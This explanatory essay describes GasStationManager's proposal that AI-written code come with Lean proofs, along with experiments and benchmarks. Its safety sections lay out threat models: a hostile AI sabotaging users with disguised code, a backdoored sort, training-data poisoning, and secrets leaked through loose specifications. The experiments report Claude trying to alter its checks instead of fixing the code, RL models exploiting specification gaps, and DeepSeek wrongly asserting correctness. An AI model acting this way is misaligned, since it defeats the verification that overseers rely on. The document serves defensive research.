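# GasStationManager's case for AI-written code with correctness proofs checked in Lean

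## What does it mean for code to come with a Lean proof?

GasStationManager, a pseudonymous independent researcher, has argued since November 2024 that an AI system that writes a program should also prove that the program meets the user's specification. The AI would write the proof in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant (software for stating mathematical claims and checking their proofs step by step). A computer could then check the proof, so the user would not have to trust the AI's claim that the program is correct.

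GasStationManager's case began with an essay, "A Proposal for Safe and Hallucination-free Coding AI", dated 4 November 2024 on the author's blog. GasStationManager announced it the next day in the Lean community's Zulip chat, in a thread titled *A proposal for Safe and Hallucinatio-free coding AI* (2024). Within hours, Shreyas Srinivas, another member of the chat, pointed out that the idea was not new. GasStationManager agreed, but answered that the real obstacle was a shortage of data, which might take a community-wide effort to fix. GasStationManager also posted two short notes on the forum LessWrong, one about the essay and one about Code with Proofs: the Arena, a website of Lean coding challenges.

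Numbered progress reports followed on the blog. *Progress Report #2* (2024), from 29 November, is mostly about translating coding problems into formal specifications. *Hallucination Detection and Recovery* (2025), from January, summarizes the essay in two claims, that formally verified code offers strong safety guarantees and that feedback from a tool like Lean can help a model with its own errors. A series published between March and July 2025 follows one programming task, a game-search algorithm, from specification to finished proof. The author also gave a talk in the Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars, a monthly online series. Lummis (2025) announced the talk for 7 August in *GSAI Seminar August 2025*, but it was postponed and took place on 11 September.

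### Specification, implementation, proof

A verified program has three parts. The specification is a precise logical statement of what must be true of the output for every permitted input. The implementation is the code that runs. The proof is a machine-checkable argument that the implementation meets the specification for all those inputs, not just the tested ones. In Lean, all three can be written in the same language and kept in one file.

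In a demonstration app that GasStationManager put online in July 2025, the user writes a specification or picks an existing one, a language model tries to write the code and the proof, and a separate program compares the result with the specification. GasStationManager (2025) wrote in *Provably-Correct Vibe Coding* that humans should "own" the specification, or at least help create it and take final responsibility for it.

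Lean checks a proof by checking its type. Every value in Lean has a type. For example, 7 is an integer and "seven" is a string of characters. A statement such as "7 is greater than 3" is also a type, and a proof of the statement is a value of that type. Checking a proof is therefore like checking that a function declared to return an integer does return one. Lean's kernel, which the Lean reference manual describes as minimal, does this checking and nothing else. People and language models seldom write finished proofs in full. Instead, they call tactics, which are small programs that build proofs for them. Because the kernel checks whatever a tactic produces, a bug in the tactic does not make Lean accept a false statement.

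Some trust is still required, and Naskrecki writes in *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* that such a design aims to concentrate it in code small enough for a person to inspect. A fault in the kernel would still matter, so several people have written their own kernels. Slides from June 2026 on the Lean website list versions in C++, Rust and Lean itself. If two kernels give different results for the same proof, at least one has a bug.

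Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one is usually easy. Similarly, it may take someone a while to factor 8051 into 83 × 97, but anyone can check the answer by multiplying. A proof search runs into dead ends, but the finished proof contains only the steps that worked, and the kernel checks only those. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it therefore doesn't matter if a language model makes up a nonsensical proof, since the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. Failed attempts use computing time, but they don't make a later proof that passes the check any less sound.

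Lean also lets a programmer write `sorry` in place of a missing proof or piece of code and keep working. Lean turns the gap into an axiom, meaning an assumption without proof, and a command that lists the axioms behind a theorem will show it. This command is useful because, according to the Lean guide to validating proofs, the editor's check marks appear beside a theorem even when an earlier result it depends on contains a `sorry`. In the workflow that GasStationManager (2025) set out in March, the code comes first, with `sorry` in place of each proof, followed by tests and then the proofs.

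### A small example

In April 2025 GasStationManager posted a short function to the Zulip chat to illustrate a problem with a testing tool. The task is to take an integer x and return an integer y that is greater than x and not negative. Here is one way to do it, with the specification as a separate theorem.

```lean
def bigger (x : Int) : Int :=
  if x ≥ 0 then x + 1 else 0

theorem bigger_spec (x : Int) :
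    bigger x > x ∧ bigger x ≥ 0 := by
  sorry
```

The first two lines are the implementation. The theorem is the specification, which requires that for any integer x, the result is greater than x and at least 0. The sign ∧ means "and", and `sorry` marks the missing proof.

The proof has two cases, one for each branch of the program. If x is 0 or more, the program returns x + 1, which is greater than x and therefore not negative. If x is below 0, the program returns 0, which is greater than x and not negative. Every integer falls into one of these cases, so this short proof covers all of the infinitely many integers.

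The specification can also go into the type of the result. Lean has subtypes for this purpose: a subtype attaches a logical condition to a value, and whoever returns the value must supply a proof of the condition. Lean's *Subtypes* gives the even numbers as an example, written `{ n : Nat // n % 2 = 0 }`, the natural numbers n that leave remainder 0 when divided by 2. With a subtype the function looks like this:

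```lean
def bigger' (x : Int) : {y : Int // y > x ∧ y ≥ 0} :=
  if h : x ≥ 0 then ⟨x + 1, by omega⟩
  else ⟨0, by omega⟩
```

Each branch now returns a pair, a number and a proof about that number. The name h refers to the fact that x ≥ 0, so that the proof in the first branch can use it. `omega`, a tactic for arithmetic with whole numbers, proves both halves of the argument above without help. If the programmer had returned x in the first branch by mistake, `omega` would have had to prove that x is greater than x, and the file would not have compiled. The proofs add no time or memory use when the program runs, because the compiled program stores an element of a subtype exactly as it stores a plain integer.

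GasStationManager's own version differs in the second branch. For a negative x, the function calls itself on 0 and so returns 1. Lean then also requires a proof that the function eventually stops calling itself. To prove this, GasStationManager gives Lean a quantity that shrinks with each call (here −x, which drops to 0).

The two styles prove the same thing. A separate theorem keeps the program uncluttered, and more theorems can be added later. A subtype puts each proof at the point in the code where the function returns a value, so it is easy to see where a proof fails. GasStationManager came to prefer subtypes for that reason. The game-search series uses a more elaborate version of the subtype style for alpha-beta pruning, a method for finding the value of a game position without examining every line of play. The specification is a short, slower program that does examine every line of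 play. The return type has three forms: an exact value, an upper bound or a lower bound, each with a proof that it agrees with the slower program. An implementation that fits this type is correct relative to that program.

A third implementation of the small task returns the absolute value of x, plus 1. The absolute value is never less than x or 0, so the result is always greater than x and at least 1, and the proof succeeds. For x = −5, the three programs return 0, 1 and 6. All three are correct because the specification requires only some number that meets two conditions. Someone who wanted the smallest such number would have to add the condition that no smaller integer meets the other two. Then 0 would be the only right answer for −5, and the other two programs would fail.

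So a proof establishes what the theorem states and nothing beyond it, which is as true of serious software as of a toy. According to the same Lean slides, a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a C library for data compression, to Lean without human help and proved it correct. The theorem on the slide is that compressing any data and then decompressing it gives back the original, provided the limit on output size is large enough. This is what most people would want to know first about a compressor. But the size of the compressed file does not occur in the theorem, and a compressor that wrapped the data in a valid file without shrinking it at all would satisfy it too. (A specification can also be plain wrong, which is a different trouble.)

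### How this differs from testing

Programmers mostly gain confidence in code by running it. A unit test runs a program on inputs that somebody picked and checks the results. Suppose a model had solved the small task by returning x times x. The square of an integer is never negative, and it is greater than the integer except at 0 and 1. The program would therefore meet both conditions in tests at 3, 10 and −5, and in tests at a million other integers if they left out 0 and 1.

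Property-based testing takes the choice of inputs away from the programmer. The programmer states a property that every result should have, and a tool generates many inputs and checks each result against it. Imperial College London's *The Specification Spectrum* sets the two approaches side by side for a sorting function. The unit test checks that the list 1, 3, 2 comes back as 1, 2, 3. The property-based test feeds in lists the tool has made up and checks that no element of the result is larger than the next. (That property is weaker than it looks. A function that returned an empty list every time would pass, and the unit test would catch it.)

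The method finds real faults. Topos Institute (2026) lists more than 200 in the basic software of AutoSAR, a shared standard for software in cars, with over 100 inconsistencies in the standard itself, and several new bugs in Dropbox. But it still tests only a sample of inputs. If a tool drew integers evenly from −100 to 100, a run of 100 draws would miss both 0 and 1 about 37 times in 100, and the squaring function would pass. Real tools tend to try small numbers early and would probably do better here, but few bugs occur at 0 and 1. The squaring function cannot be proved correct, because the statement is false at 0 and a single false case rules out a proof.

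GasStationManager (2025) ran into this gap in the game-search task. Anthropic's Claude wrote an implementation with 12 branches that needed proofs, and the testing script could test only about 10 random game trees within its two-minute time limit. The code passed on all of them. GasStationManager then tried to prove the code correct by hand, got stuck, and realised that the code was wrong. A longer run of 200 samples found one failure. By July the script could test 25 to 30 samples per run, but GasStationManager still found that passing them was not conclusive.

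Testing is still useful alongside proofs, and not only as a quick first filter. Amazon's access-control language Cedar has a model in Lean, but the code that customers use is written in Rust, another programming language. Theorems about the model apply to the Rust code only to the extent that the two behave alike. Cedar's developers check this by running about 100 million random comparisons a night, according to a talk summary from AI Engineer (2026).

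### Pure code and everything else

The functions above are all pure, meaning that their output depends only on their input and running them changes nothing else. For example, `bigger 4` always returns 5. A function that reads a file or fetches a web page can return different results for the same call, depending on what is on the disk or what the server sends. One can still prove things about such code, but the theorem then needs assumptions about how the disk and the network behave, and Lean's kernel cannot check whether those assumptions are true.

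Lean is a pure functional language that uses types to separate pure code from impure code. Code that prints, reads files or uses a network has the label IO (for input and output) in its type, so anyone reading the program can see where it is. The day after the essay appeared, Srinivas objected that useful programs are almost always impure, often because they perform IO, while the proposal calls for pure functions for the sake of the proofs. GasStationManager called the point fair and gave a self-described partial, non-expert answer, saying that the label exists so that the rest of the program can stay pure. If a machine has verified all the pure parts, and the IO parts are small enough to check by hand, GasStationManager might be prepared to trust the whole program.

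The finished game-search function of July 2025 also has IO in its type, apparently left over from when it printed test results. Any value it returns still comes with a proof, but the type also allows the function to print something, or to stop with an error and return no value. This hardly matters for a search routine or a compressor, where the IO is a few lines around a large pure core. It matters much more for a web server, where much of what goes wrong involves communication with databases and other machines.

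## Why does GasStationManager want AI-written code to carry proofs?

GasStationManager's main reason is safety, and the worry is about sabotage more than ordinary bugs. Spelled out, the argument that GasStationManager gave in *Towards Safe and Hallucination-Free Coding AIs*, the abstract of the 2025 seminar talk, has three steps:

1. If an AI of superhuman intelligence ever wanted to harm humanity, its easiest and most damaging attack would be to write malicious code that looks like ordinary code and convince people to run it.
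2. People can check a machine-checkable proof without trusting the AI that wrote it.
3. People should therefore require AIs to deliver proofs of correctness with their code.

The abstract contains no argument for the first step. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, provides some support for it in his February 2026 essay *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* Heartbleed, an accidental bug in the encryption library OpenSSL, survived two years of code review. De Moura argues that someone who poisoned a model's training data could plant subtle flaws in all the software the model works on. The attacker would not need a superhuman AI, and could study the tests in advance to get past them.

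It is more doubtful that disguised code would be a hostile AI's *easiest* attack. GasStationManager has suggested connecting the demo app to Claude Code, a coding agent that can run commands on its user's computer. Such an agent has less need to convince anyone to run a program. An AI could also talk people into harmful acts that don't involve code.

The second step is logically sound. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the same point in *Provably safe systems*, arguing that people can validate a proof whether or not the AI that produced it shares human goals. But someone has to build a checker that a hostile author cannot fool. Two weeks after the essay appeared, GasStationManager (2024) reported in *Progress Report #1* that Lean experts had already found ways around the checks on the Arena website, and admitted underestimating the problem. The result was *SafeVerify*, a stricter program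 for comparing submitted code and proofs with a specification.

The third step holds only if the specification rules out the harm people are worried about, because the proof shows only that the code meets the specification. The protocol also protects people only if they refuse to run code without a proof, which will mean refusing some correct code that the AI could not prove correct.

### Which attacks a proof would stop

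A full specification for a function that sorts a list of 64-bit integers requires the result to be in ascending order and to contain the same integers as the input, each the same number of times. For any given input, only one list meets both conditions.

Suppose a hostile AI wrote a sorting function that works correctly unless the list contains one secret number, in which case it drops an entry. The chance that a million random numbers include the secret one is about 1 in 18 trillion, so random testing would almost certainly miss the flaw, and a reviewer might miss it too. But the AI could not prove the function correct. A pure function also cannot delete files or send data over a network.

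Other kinds of harm remain possible. The specification doesn't limit running time, so the function could take hours on certain inputs. De Moura describes another timing problem, an encryption library whose running time varies with the bits of a secret key, so an attacker could learn about the key even though every output is right. Programmers can specify and prove that code has no such leaks, but they need a way to reason about timing and memory, which a specification of outputs does not provide.

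When a specification allows several right answers, as the one for `bigger` does, a hostile AI can choose among them. Suppose a function receives a secret key and may return any number above some minimum. It could return a number that contains the key, and the proof would still pass. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* raises the option of limiting untrusted AIs to tasks where people can verify that an answer is the only right one, then asks what fraction of economically valuable work this would cover. It would cover sorting, but many programming tasks have more than one acceptable answer.

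### Would users choose the safer tool?

The other half of GasStationManager's case is that Lean might reduce hallucination, which in these experiments means syntactically valid code that gives wrong outputs on hidden tests. In January 2025 GasStationManager described two ways this might happen. While a model is working on a problem, feedback from Lean can expose an error and help the model fix it. A model could also be trained on verified algorithms and their proofs, starting with the basics and moving on to harder material.

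GasStationManager chose to work on hallucination first because of incentives. At the time, models were better at writing correct code than at proving it correct. GasStationManager feared that if this continued, people would prefer a tool that produced unverified code but claimed to solve more problems. For example, many programmers would choose a tool that solves 80 of 100 tasks without proofs over one that solves 40 with them. But if working with Lean also made a model a better programmer, the safer tool could also be the more capable one.

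This reasoning has a gap, because Lean's feedback could improve a model without leading anyone to ask for proofs. In GasStationManager's first experiment, a model corrected its program after tests against the specification found counterexamples, and nobody proved the finished program correct. A company could use Lean the same way while its model writes a program, then deliver the code without a proof.

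Proofs that are easy to produce would address the problem more directly. De Moura expects verification to stop being a burden once AI can write verified software as easily as unverified software. The model that produced the zlib proof had no special training in theorem proving, and de Moura concludes that AI capability is no longer the barrier. That seems a lot to conclude from one library, and de Moura grants that zlib has a clear written standard and is simpler than a database engine or a distributed system.

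Making coding AIs stronger can also both help and harm safety. In *GasStationManager's Shortform*, GasStationManager described the long-term aim as coding AIs with superhuman ability. In July 2025 GasStationManager added that recursive self-improvement, in which AIs keep getting better at improving themselves, would ultimately take some form of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The proposed protocol covers only code that people check before they run it, so it offers no protection when someone uses the same model and skips the check.

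### The argument from the volume of code

De Moura's essay is mainly about a different problem, which is that AI can write code faster than people can review it. De Moura wrote in February 2026 that AI generates 25–30% of new code at Google and Microsoft, and warned that people stop reviewing carefully when the code is good enough most of the time. Runtime Verification's *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof* adds that attackers with AI can try exploits faster than people can review code, though the company sells verification and has an interest in saying so. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) extends the point to mathematics, arguing that informal expert review will not keep up with increasingly superhuman arguments.

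This argument would apply equally to a hostile AI and to a friendly one that wrote more code than anyone could read and made honest mistakes in it.

A critical LessWrong post, *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, describes GasStationManager's safety case as the hope that an easily obtained signal could catch an AI's mistakes "without you having to manually audit all outputs". That is the critics' wording. In the November 2024 discussion, GasStationManager came close to this idea by offering to check the IO parts of a program by hand if a machine had verified the rest. The remark implies that people would have less code to read, but GasStationManager was not claiming there that the volume of AI code will overwhelm them.

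The argument depends on how carefully people read AI-written code, but the figures for Google and Microsoft show only how much of the new code came from AI. On how people read it, de Moura quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who described accepting every change an AI made without reading it. But Karpathy later described a more cautious routine for code that mattered, so even his example does not show that people skip review where mistakes would do the most damage.

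### Who writes the specification?

The July 2025 demo app is a small working version of the protocol. The user supplies a specification and an access key for a model such as Claude Sonnet, Gemini or Grok 4. For the task in the previous section, the user would supply the first line of `bigger` and the theorem `bigger_spec`, and the model would write the code and the proof.

The model works with LeanTool, GasStationManager's tool for running Lean. LeanTool passes on Lean's error messages so that the model can correct its attempts, and it helps the model test its code against the specification. SafeVerify makes the final check. If the file passes, the user has a program with a proof and doesn't have to read the code or the proof, but does have to get the specification right.

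When GasStationManager announced the app, another member of the chat, Ping J, pointed to CLOVER, a paper on generating code, specification and documentation together. GasStationManager broadly agreed with the paper's goals but wanted people to own the specification, mainly for reasons of AI safety. GasStationManager did not elaborate, but the concern is probably that an AI that wrote both the code and the specification could choose a specification that allowed harmful behavior, then give a valid proof that its code met it.

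A commenter on *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* follows a similar rule and writes the main theorem statements with as little AI help as possible. The statements may then contain the commenter's own mistakes, which are hopefully random, but no deliberate manipulation. Random mistakes can also do harm, but a hostile AI cannot plan around them in advance. *Asking the Right Question* gives a more speculative reason, which is that knowing what a human wants may be inseparable from being human. This reason would apply even to an AI with good intentions.

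Taking responsibility for a specification requires some skill. In one of GasStationManager's test problems, the program must determine the result of a vote when some voters have not yet decided. The formal specification is about as long as the program and contains many conditions that must hold "for every" or "for some" number of upvotes. GasStationManager believes that people want vibe coding, which means describing a program to an AI and accepting the result without studying the code. These people may not want to study Lean specifications either.

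The app's planned features therefore include autoformalization, the automatic translation of a plain-language description into a formal specification. This fits GasStationManager's position that people need only be closely involved and take final responsibility. But users who cannot read the specification could take only nominal responsibility for it.

### The shortage of training data

In 2024, models had few examples of programs with Lean specifications and proofs to learn from. GasStationManager hoped volunteers would supply more through the Arena, where users post challenges with formal specifications and submit solutions with proofs. By 19 November 2024, some visitors had contributed challenges and solutions. GasStationManager's companion dataset in *CodeProofBenchmark* stayed small, with fewer than 1,000 items and one contributor.

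*FormalizeWithTest* is an attempt to produce specifications in bulk. It starts with existing programming problems that come with tests. A language model translates each problem into a Lean specification, and a script then checks the translation against the tests. For a problem that asks for the sum of two integers, the specification might be `a + b = out`, and a test might give 2 and 3 as inputs and 5 as the output. The script puts in the numbers and tries to prove or disprove that 2 + 3 = 5, which checks the specification without anyone having to write the addition program.

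GasStationManager tried this on 30 fairly easy competition problems. Claude Sonnet 3.5 produced 17 specifications without syntax errors. Of these, 10 passed all their tests, 1 failed a test, and the script could not decide whether the other 6 passed. GasStationManager thought that getting a passing specification for a third of the problems was enough to start producing sizable datasets.

A specification that demands too little will fit every test. For example, one that accepted any integer as the sum of 2 and 3 would accept the correct answer, 5. To catch it, the script would also need wrong answers, such as 6, that a good specification must reject. GasStationManager (2024) argued in *Autoformalization of Coding Problems* that a wrong specification was very unlikely to fit the tests by accident, which is plausible when the specification demands the wrong output rather than too little.

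This matters less for training than for use. In the same discussion, Thomas Zhu, another member of the chat, said that reinforcement learning does not require the formal version of a problem to be faithful to the original. A model can train on a mistranslated problem as long as Lean can check the answer. Zhu added that correctness is crucial for benchmarks.

Srinivas had several objections to the plan. Srinivas wanted the essay to survey earlier work, including work on generating programs from specifications without AI. The idea is indeed not new, since Tegmark and Omohundro trace code that carries its own proof to George Necula's 1998 thesis. Srinivas also raised the problem of impure code, for which GasStationManager had only the partial answer about small IO parts. Lean developers have since begun to work on both this problem and the data shortage. *CSLib* (2026) presents a Lean library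 that includes algorithms with proofs of correctness, and an intermediate language, Boole, for reasoning about everyday imperative code (code that changes stored values step by step).

Srinivas's third objection was that companies that train models gain far more from the data than the people who create it. Srinivas thought open access to the models would not be fair payment, given how much they cost to run, and wanted contributors to share in the revenue, for example through guaranteed investment in proof assistants and mathematics. GasStationManager replied that the community could choose a license that bars commercial use, and that a bounty system could pay people directly. Srinivas answered that recent experience had shown how little AI companies' good faith could be relied on. A license does little against a company that ignores it, so bounties seem the better answer. At least one other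 member of the chat, Vadim Fomin, was already building a bounty system for theorems.

Others doubted that volunteers would need to write so much data. Mathematician Kevin Buzzard mentioned that people were thinking of generating it synthetically, and Xiyu Zhai did not think a huge amount was necessary. The zlib proof supports Zhai's view, though general-purpose models may well have learned from the large amount of Lean mathematics online.

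### How does this compare with provably safe AI?

Tegmark and Omohundro want proofs for more than programs. They envision chips that run only code with a proof of compliance, and DNA synthesis machines and drones that will not operate without a proof of safety. GasStationManager's proposal corresponds to one part of this plan. In both, AI writes the code and the proof, and people keep control of the specification, although Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to help with that too. The plans differ most in enforcement. GasStationManager relies on people to demand proofs, which is much easier to introduce than hardware that requires them, but also much easier to bypass.

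Critics of the larger plan object that proofs apply to mathematical models, and that nobody can model a human body well enough to prove that a piece of DNA is harmless. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone could specify that an AI will not exploit human psychology. Neither objection applies to a sorting function, because a specification can cover everything that matters about its output.

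But the first one returns when software controls something physical. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* gives the example of a nuclear reactor controller. A proof that the reactor stays safe needs assumptions about how its temperature changes. More detailed assumptions make the theorem longer, and somebody has to review it.

Critics also point out that a proof about a machine does not show that the machine you are using is the one the proof describes. This is a smaller problem for software that people compile themselves, since they can compile the same file that Lean checked, though they still have to trust the compiler and the chip. It is a serious problem for a program on someone else's server, where users cannot easily tell which code is running.

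Effects on other systems are harder to deal with. A program with network access could send a series of ordinary-looking requests that together trigger an unknown bug in a database elsewhere. To rule this out completely, the specification would have to describe that database, including the bug. A more practical specification would allow only a short list of servers and kinds of request, which would leave fewer openings for an attack but also limit what the program could usefully do.

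## Can Lean help a model find its own mistakes and prove its code?

When a language model tries to prove its program correct and fails, the program may be wrong, or the model may just be bad at proofs. GasStationManager therefore called a failed proof "a very weak signal". A counterexample is much stronger evidence, because a program that returns 2 where the specification requires 1 is wrong by that specification. For this reason, GasStationManager's 2025 experiments start with testing and leave proof until last.

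These were small, early experiments on models that newer ones have since replaced. They are useful mainly for showing how the method works. The 2026 benchmark results further down are better evidence of what models can do now.

### How LeanTool works

LeanTool, which the demo app uses, lets a language model run its code in Lean, read the output and any error messages, and try again. According to LeanTool's entry in Reservoir, Lean's package index, models often got Lean's syntax wrong because the language had changed so quickly.

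Error messages don't help much with a half-finished proof. In December 2024, GasStationManager noticed that Claude Sonnet tended to write an outline first, with `sorry` for the missing parts, but running Lean on the outline did not show what had to be proved in place of each `sorry`. LeanTool now extracts these goals and passes them to the model. For the first branch of `bigger`, the goal would be to prove that x + 1 is greater than x and at least 0, given that x is at least 0. In *LeanTool feature* (June 2025), GasStationManager announced an experimental addition to help models use automatic provers on the smaller goals.

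LeanTool originally managed the whole exchange with the model. By March 2025 it could also run as a plain Lean service inside coding assistants such as Cursor and Claude Code, which manage the exchange themselves.

### The voting problem

The first experiment, from January 2025, used a single problem from a programming competition. In the problem, x people will upvote a comment, y will downvote it, and z more will vote, but nobody knows which way. The program must return "+" if the upvotes are certain to win, "-" if the downvotes are, "0" if a tie is certain, and "?" if more than one result is possible.

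GasStationManager began with the 30 problems from the FormalizeWithTest trial, 10 of which had usable specifications. Claude Sonnet 3.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek v3 tried to solve those 10 without seeing the specifications. GasStationManager wanted programs that ran but gave wrong answers, and so excluded problems that every model solved and problems for which no model wrote valid Lean. That left one problem, on which DeepSeek's program had failed one of four hidden tests.

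DeepSeek's program first works out the lowest and highest possible number of upvotes, x and x + z, and of downvotes, y and y + z. It returns "+" if the lowest number of upvotes is above the highest number of downvotes, and "-" in the opposite case. Both of these branches are right. The next one is not:

```lean
else if min_up == min_down && max_up == max_down then "0"
```

The second condition is redundant, because x + z equals y + z whenever x equals y. The program therefore reports a certain tie whenever x and y are equal, even if there are undecided voters. If x, y and z are all 1, the undecided person's vote decides the result, so the right answer is "?", but the program returns "0".

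In the specification, the variable k is the number of undecided voters who vote up. There are then x + k upvotes and y + (z − k) downvotes, and the answer "0" is right only if these are equal for every k from 0 to z. Plausible, Lean's library for property-based testing, could not test a statement containing such a variable, so GasStationManager wrote a script that used Plausible only to generate inputs. The script ran the program on each input, put the numbers into the specification, and tried to prove or disprove the result.

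The script proved that the program's answers were right for 83 of 100 random inputs and wrong for the other 17. The program is wrong only when x equals y and z is above 0. The failure rate was high partly because the inputs were small numbers, which often meet that condition. If the numbers had been drawn evenly from the problem's full range of 0 to 100, only about 1 input in 100 would have exposed the bug.

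GasStationManager then gave DeepSeek the specification, the program DeepSeek had written and the 17 failures. DeepSeek changed the faulty condition to require that x equals y and z is 0, and the new program passed all four hidden tests. The program is also correct in general, since a tie can't be certain if even one voter is undecided.

In a separate attempt, DeepSeek received the specification and the program but no failures. The prompt asked it to review the program and suggested trying some inputs. DeepSeek concluded that the program was correct, arguing that if x equals y, the totals stay equal however the undecided people vote. It then wrote the correctness theorem with `sorry` in place of a proof and added a comment leaving the proof as an exercise.

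DeepSeek had the specification both times, so it probably fixed its mistake because of the counterexamples. But this compares only one attempt with counterexamples and one without, on one problem. GPT-4o made the same mistake in a later run and also fixed it when shown the failures.

### Finding a mistake is easier than fixing it

Two more cases followed in February. One problem asks for a square table of numbers in which every row and column adds up to k. Claude Sonnet 3.5 wrote a program that put too much in the last column, and it failed on 37 of the 68 valid inputs that GasStationManager (2025) tested. When shown the failures, Claude found a correct solution. Each row has two numbers that add up to k, placed one position along from those in the row above.

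The other problem asks for the inverse of a number a modulo a prime p, meaning a number x such that a times x leaves remainder 1 when divided by p. Plausible found that GPT-4o's program failed for a = 13 and p = 5. GPT-4o acknowledged the error and tried various repairs, but none worked. Two other models, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, produced correct programs when given the faulty one. GasStationManager argued that detecting an error is valuable even when the first model can't fix it, because it shows where to spend more computing time or try another model.

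### The FVAPPS run

A larger experiment used FVAPPS, Quinn Dougherty and Ronak Mehta's dataset of 4,715 programming problems with theorem statements in Lean. In *Hallucination Detection on FVAPPS*, GasStationManager selected the 869 problems that had passed the dataset's quality checks and had unit tests. The models wrote programs without seeing the tests. GasStationManager picked out the programs that ran but failed the tests, then checked whether Plausible could find the errors from the theorems alone.

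GPT-4o attempted 391 problems before the cost became too high, and 60 of its programs were wrong in this sense. Plausible found counterexamples for 37 of them (62%). DeepSeek v3 had 65 wrong programs. GasStationManager tested 58 of these and found counterexamples for 29 (50%).

One detected error was in GPT-4o's program for calculating how many days a road crew needs to finish a road. The crew can lay one unit a day, spells of good and bad weather alternate, and at least half the road must be laid in good weather. For one unit of road, the answer is one day, but the program returned 2 when good and bad days alternated because it also counted the bad day after the work was finished.

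At least some of the misses happened because the theorems did not fully specify the problem. In one problem, the program receives a list of strings and must find the length of the longest subsequence that occurs in only one of them, or return −1 if there is none. For the list "aaa", "aaa", "aa" the answer is −1, because "aaa" occurs twice. DeepSeek's program overlooks duplicates and returns 3. But the theorems require only that the answer is at least −1 and at most the length of the longest string, and that a list of one string gives that string's length. An answer of 3 satisfies them, so testing against these theorems could not have caught the error.

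Weak specifications can also spoil training. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) rewarded models for writing programs that passed a verifier for Dafny, another language for verified programming. The average reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but some of the gain came from models exploiting gaps in the specifications without solving the intended problem.

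The opposite fault also occurred in the FVAPPS run. One problem concerns moves on a grid to a target point whose coordinates are always positive, but a theorem in the dataset requires the program to give the same answer when one of those coordinates changes sign. Plausible rejected GPT-4o's program for breaking this rule at (−1, 1). The program was wrong for another reason, but a correct program written only for positive coordinates could have failed the same theorem.

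GasStationManager tested only programs already known to be wrong, so the run doesn't show how often the method would reject correct ones. The quality checks offer some reassurance, since they had included one solution by Claude Sonnet 3.5 for each of these problems and Plausible had found no counterexample to any of them. But another correct solution might behave differently on inputs that the problem leaves out.

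### Alpha-beta pruning

In a longer program, it is harder to tell which part caused a wrong answer. In March 2025, GasStationManager proposed testing each part separately, with alpha-beta pruning as the example.

Minimax, the slower program that serves as the specification, assumes that both players choose their best moves. Alpha-beta pruning makes the same assumption but skips lines of play that cannot change the result. Suppose a player has one move worth 3 and is considering a second move, but the opponent has a reply to it that leaves the player with 1. The player can reject the second move without looking at the opponent's other replies.

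The function receives a position and two numbers, alpha and beta. If the position's minimax value lies between them, the function must return it exactly. Otherwise it only has to report that the value is at most alpha or at least beta. The return type has a form for each of these three cases, and each form includes a proof of what it states about the minimax value. For example, to return 7 as the exact value, the function must include a proof that minimax also gives 7.

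Each `sorry` that stands in for one of these proofs leaves a goal, which the program checks while it runs. For example, just before returning 7 as an exact value, the program runs minimax and prints an error message if the result isn't 7. The message shows which branch went wrong and on what input.

A function that runs plain minimax on the whole position and returns the result as an exact value would also satisfy this type, with an almost trivial proof. It would be correct but pointless, since speed is the only reason to use alpha-beta pruning, and the type does not constrain speed.

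This problem came up in May 2025, when GasStationManager tried the method with Claude Sonnet 3.7. Claude wrote the whole program at once, including the bug that only the longer test run exposed. The failing position has three moves. The first two are each worth 1 to the player, and the third is worth 100, the maximum. Claude's program stopped after finding that the second move was no better than the first, so it returned 1. When shown the failure, Claude first tried to change the checks instead of the program. GasStationManager noted that some of its later fixes called minimax, which defeats the purpose.

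Claude had also written the 12 checks itself. Two of them did not match the goals Lean gave, which was an earlier warning.

A week later GasStationManager (2025) tried Gemini 2.5 Pro, this time asking it to build the program in small steps and run the tests after each one. In this version of the algorithm, a value changes sign when the search moves from one player's turn to the other's. Gemini also changed the sign when moving between two options for the same player, but later found and corrected the error. The finished program passed 200 random tests.

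Gemini could not fill in the proofs. GasStationManager worked through them by hand and judged the program essentially correct, except that a few branches returned alpha as an exact value instead of an upper bound. This mistake never changes the search's final result, but Lean would not accept a proof that alpha is exact when it isn't. The two trials are not a fair comparison of the models, because Gemini had better instructions and a slightly simpler task, but they suggest that testing in small steps helps.

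### Can models now write the proofs?

In 2025, models were much weaker at writing code with proofs in Lean than in Dafny. On the vericoding benchmark, where a model must write both code and proof from a formal specification, reported success rates were 27% in Lean and 82% in Dafny. Dafny leaves much of the routine proving to an automatic solver, whereas Lean needs a complete proof.

In *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues checked whether AI-written programs that pass their tests can also be proved correct. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 wrote programs for Verina, a set of 189 small Lean tasks, and for VeriBench, a harder set of 153. If a program passed its tests, the same model had up to 50 attempts to prove it correct and then up to 50 to prove it wrong.

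On Verina, 142 of Claude's programs passed the tests, but Claude proved only 29 correct, or 15% of all tasks. GPT-5.1 proved 35, or 19%. On VeriBench, each model proved only one program correct (0.7%), although 60 of Claude's and 44 of GPT-5.1's had passed the tests. Neither model proved any of its programs wrong. Most of the unproved programs may well be correct, so the low figures reflect failures to find proofs more than undetected bugs. The results also support GasStationManager's point about failed proofs, since even 50 failures in a row did not show whether a program was wrong.

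The way a model works greatly affects how many tasks it solves. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 423 tasks from the vericoding benchmark, including all of Verina. With five attempts and no reasoning before each answer, the model solved 24.6%. When Yao let it reason, keep its earlier attempts in view and search Lean's mathematics library, it solved 60.3% within 10 calls to the model and 95.0% within 50. On Verina alone it reached 96.3%.

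This is close to LeanTool's loop, but Lean's feedback alone cannot explain the improvement, because the model received Lean's error messages in the weaker set-up too. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini, also with 50 calls, reached only 57.0%.

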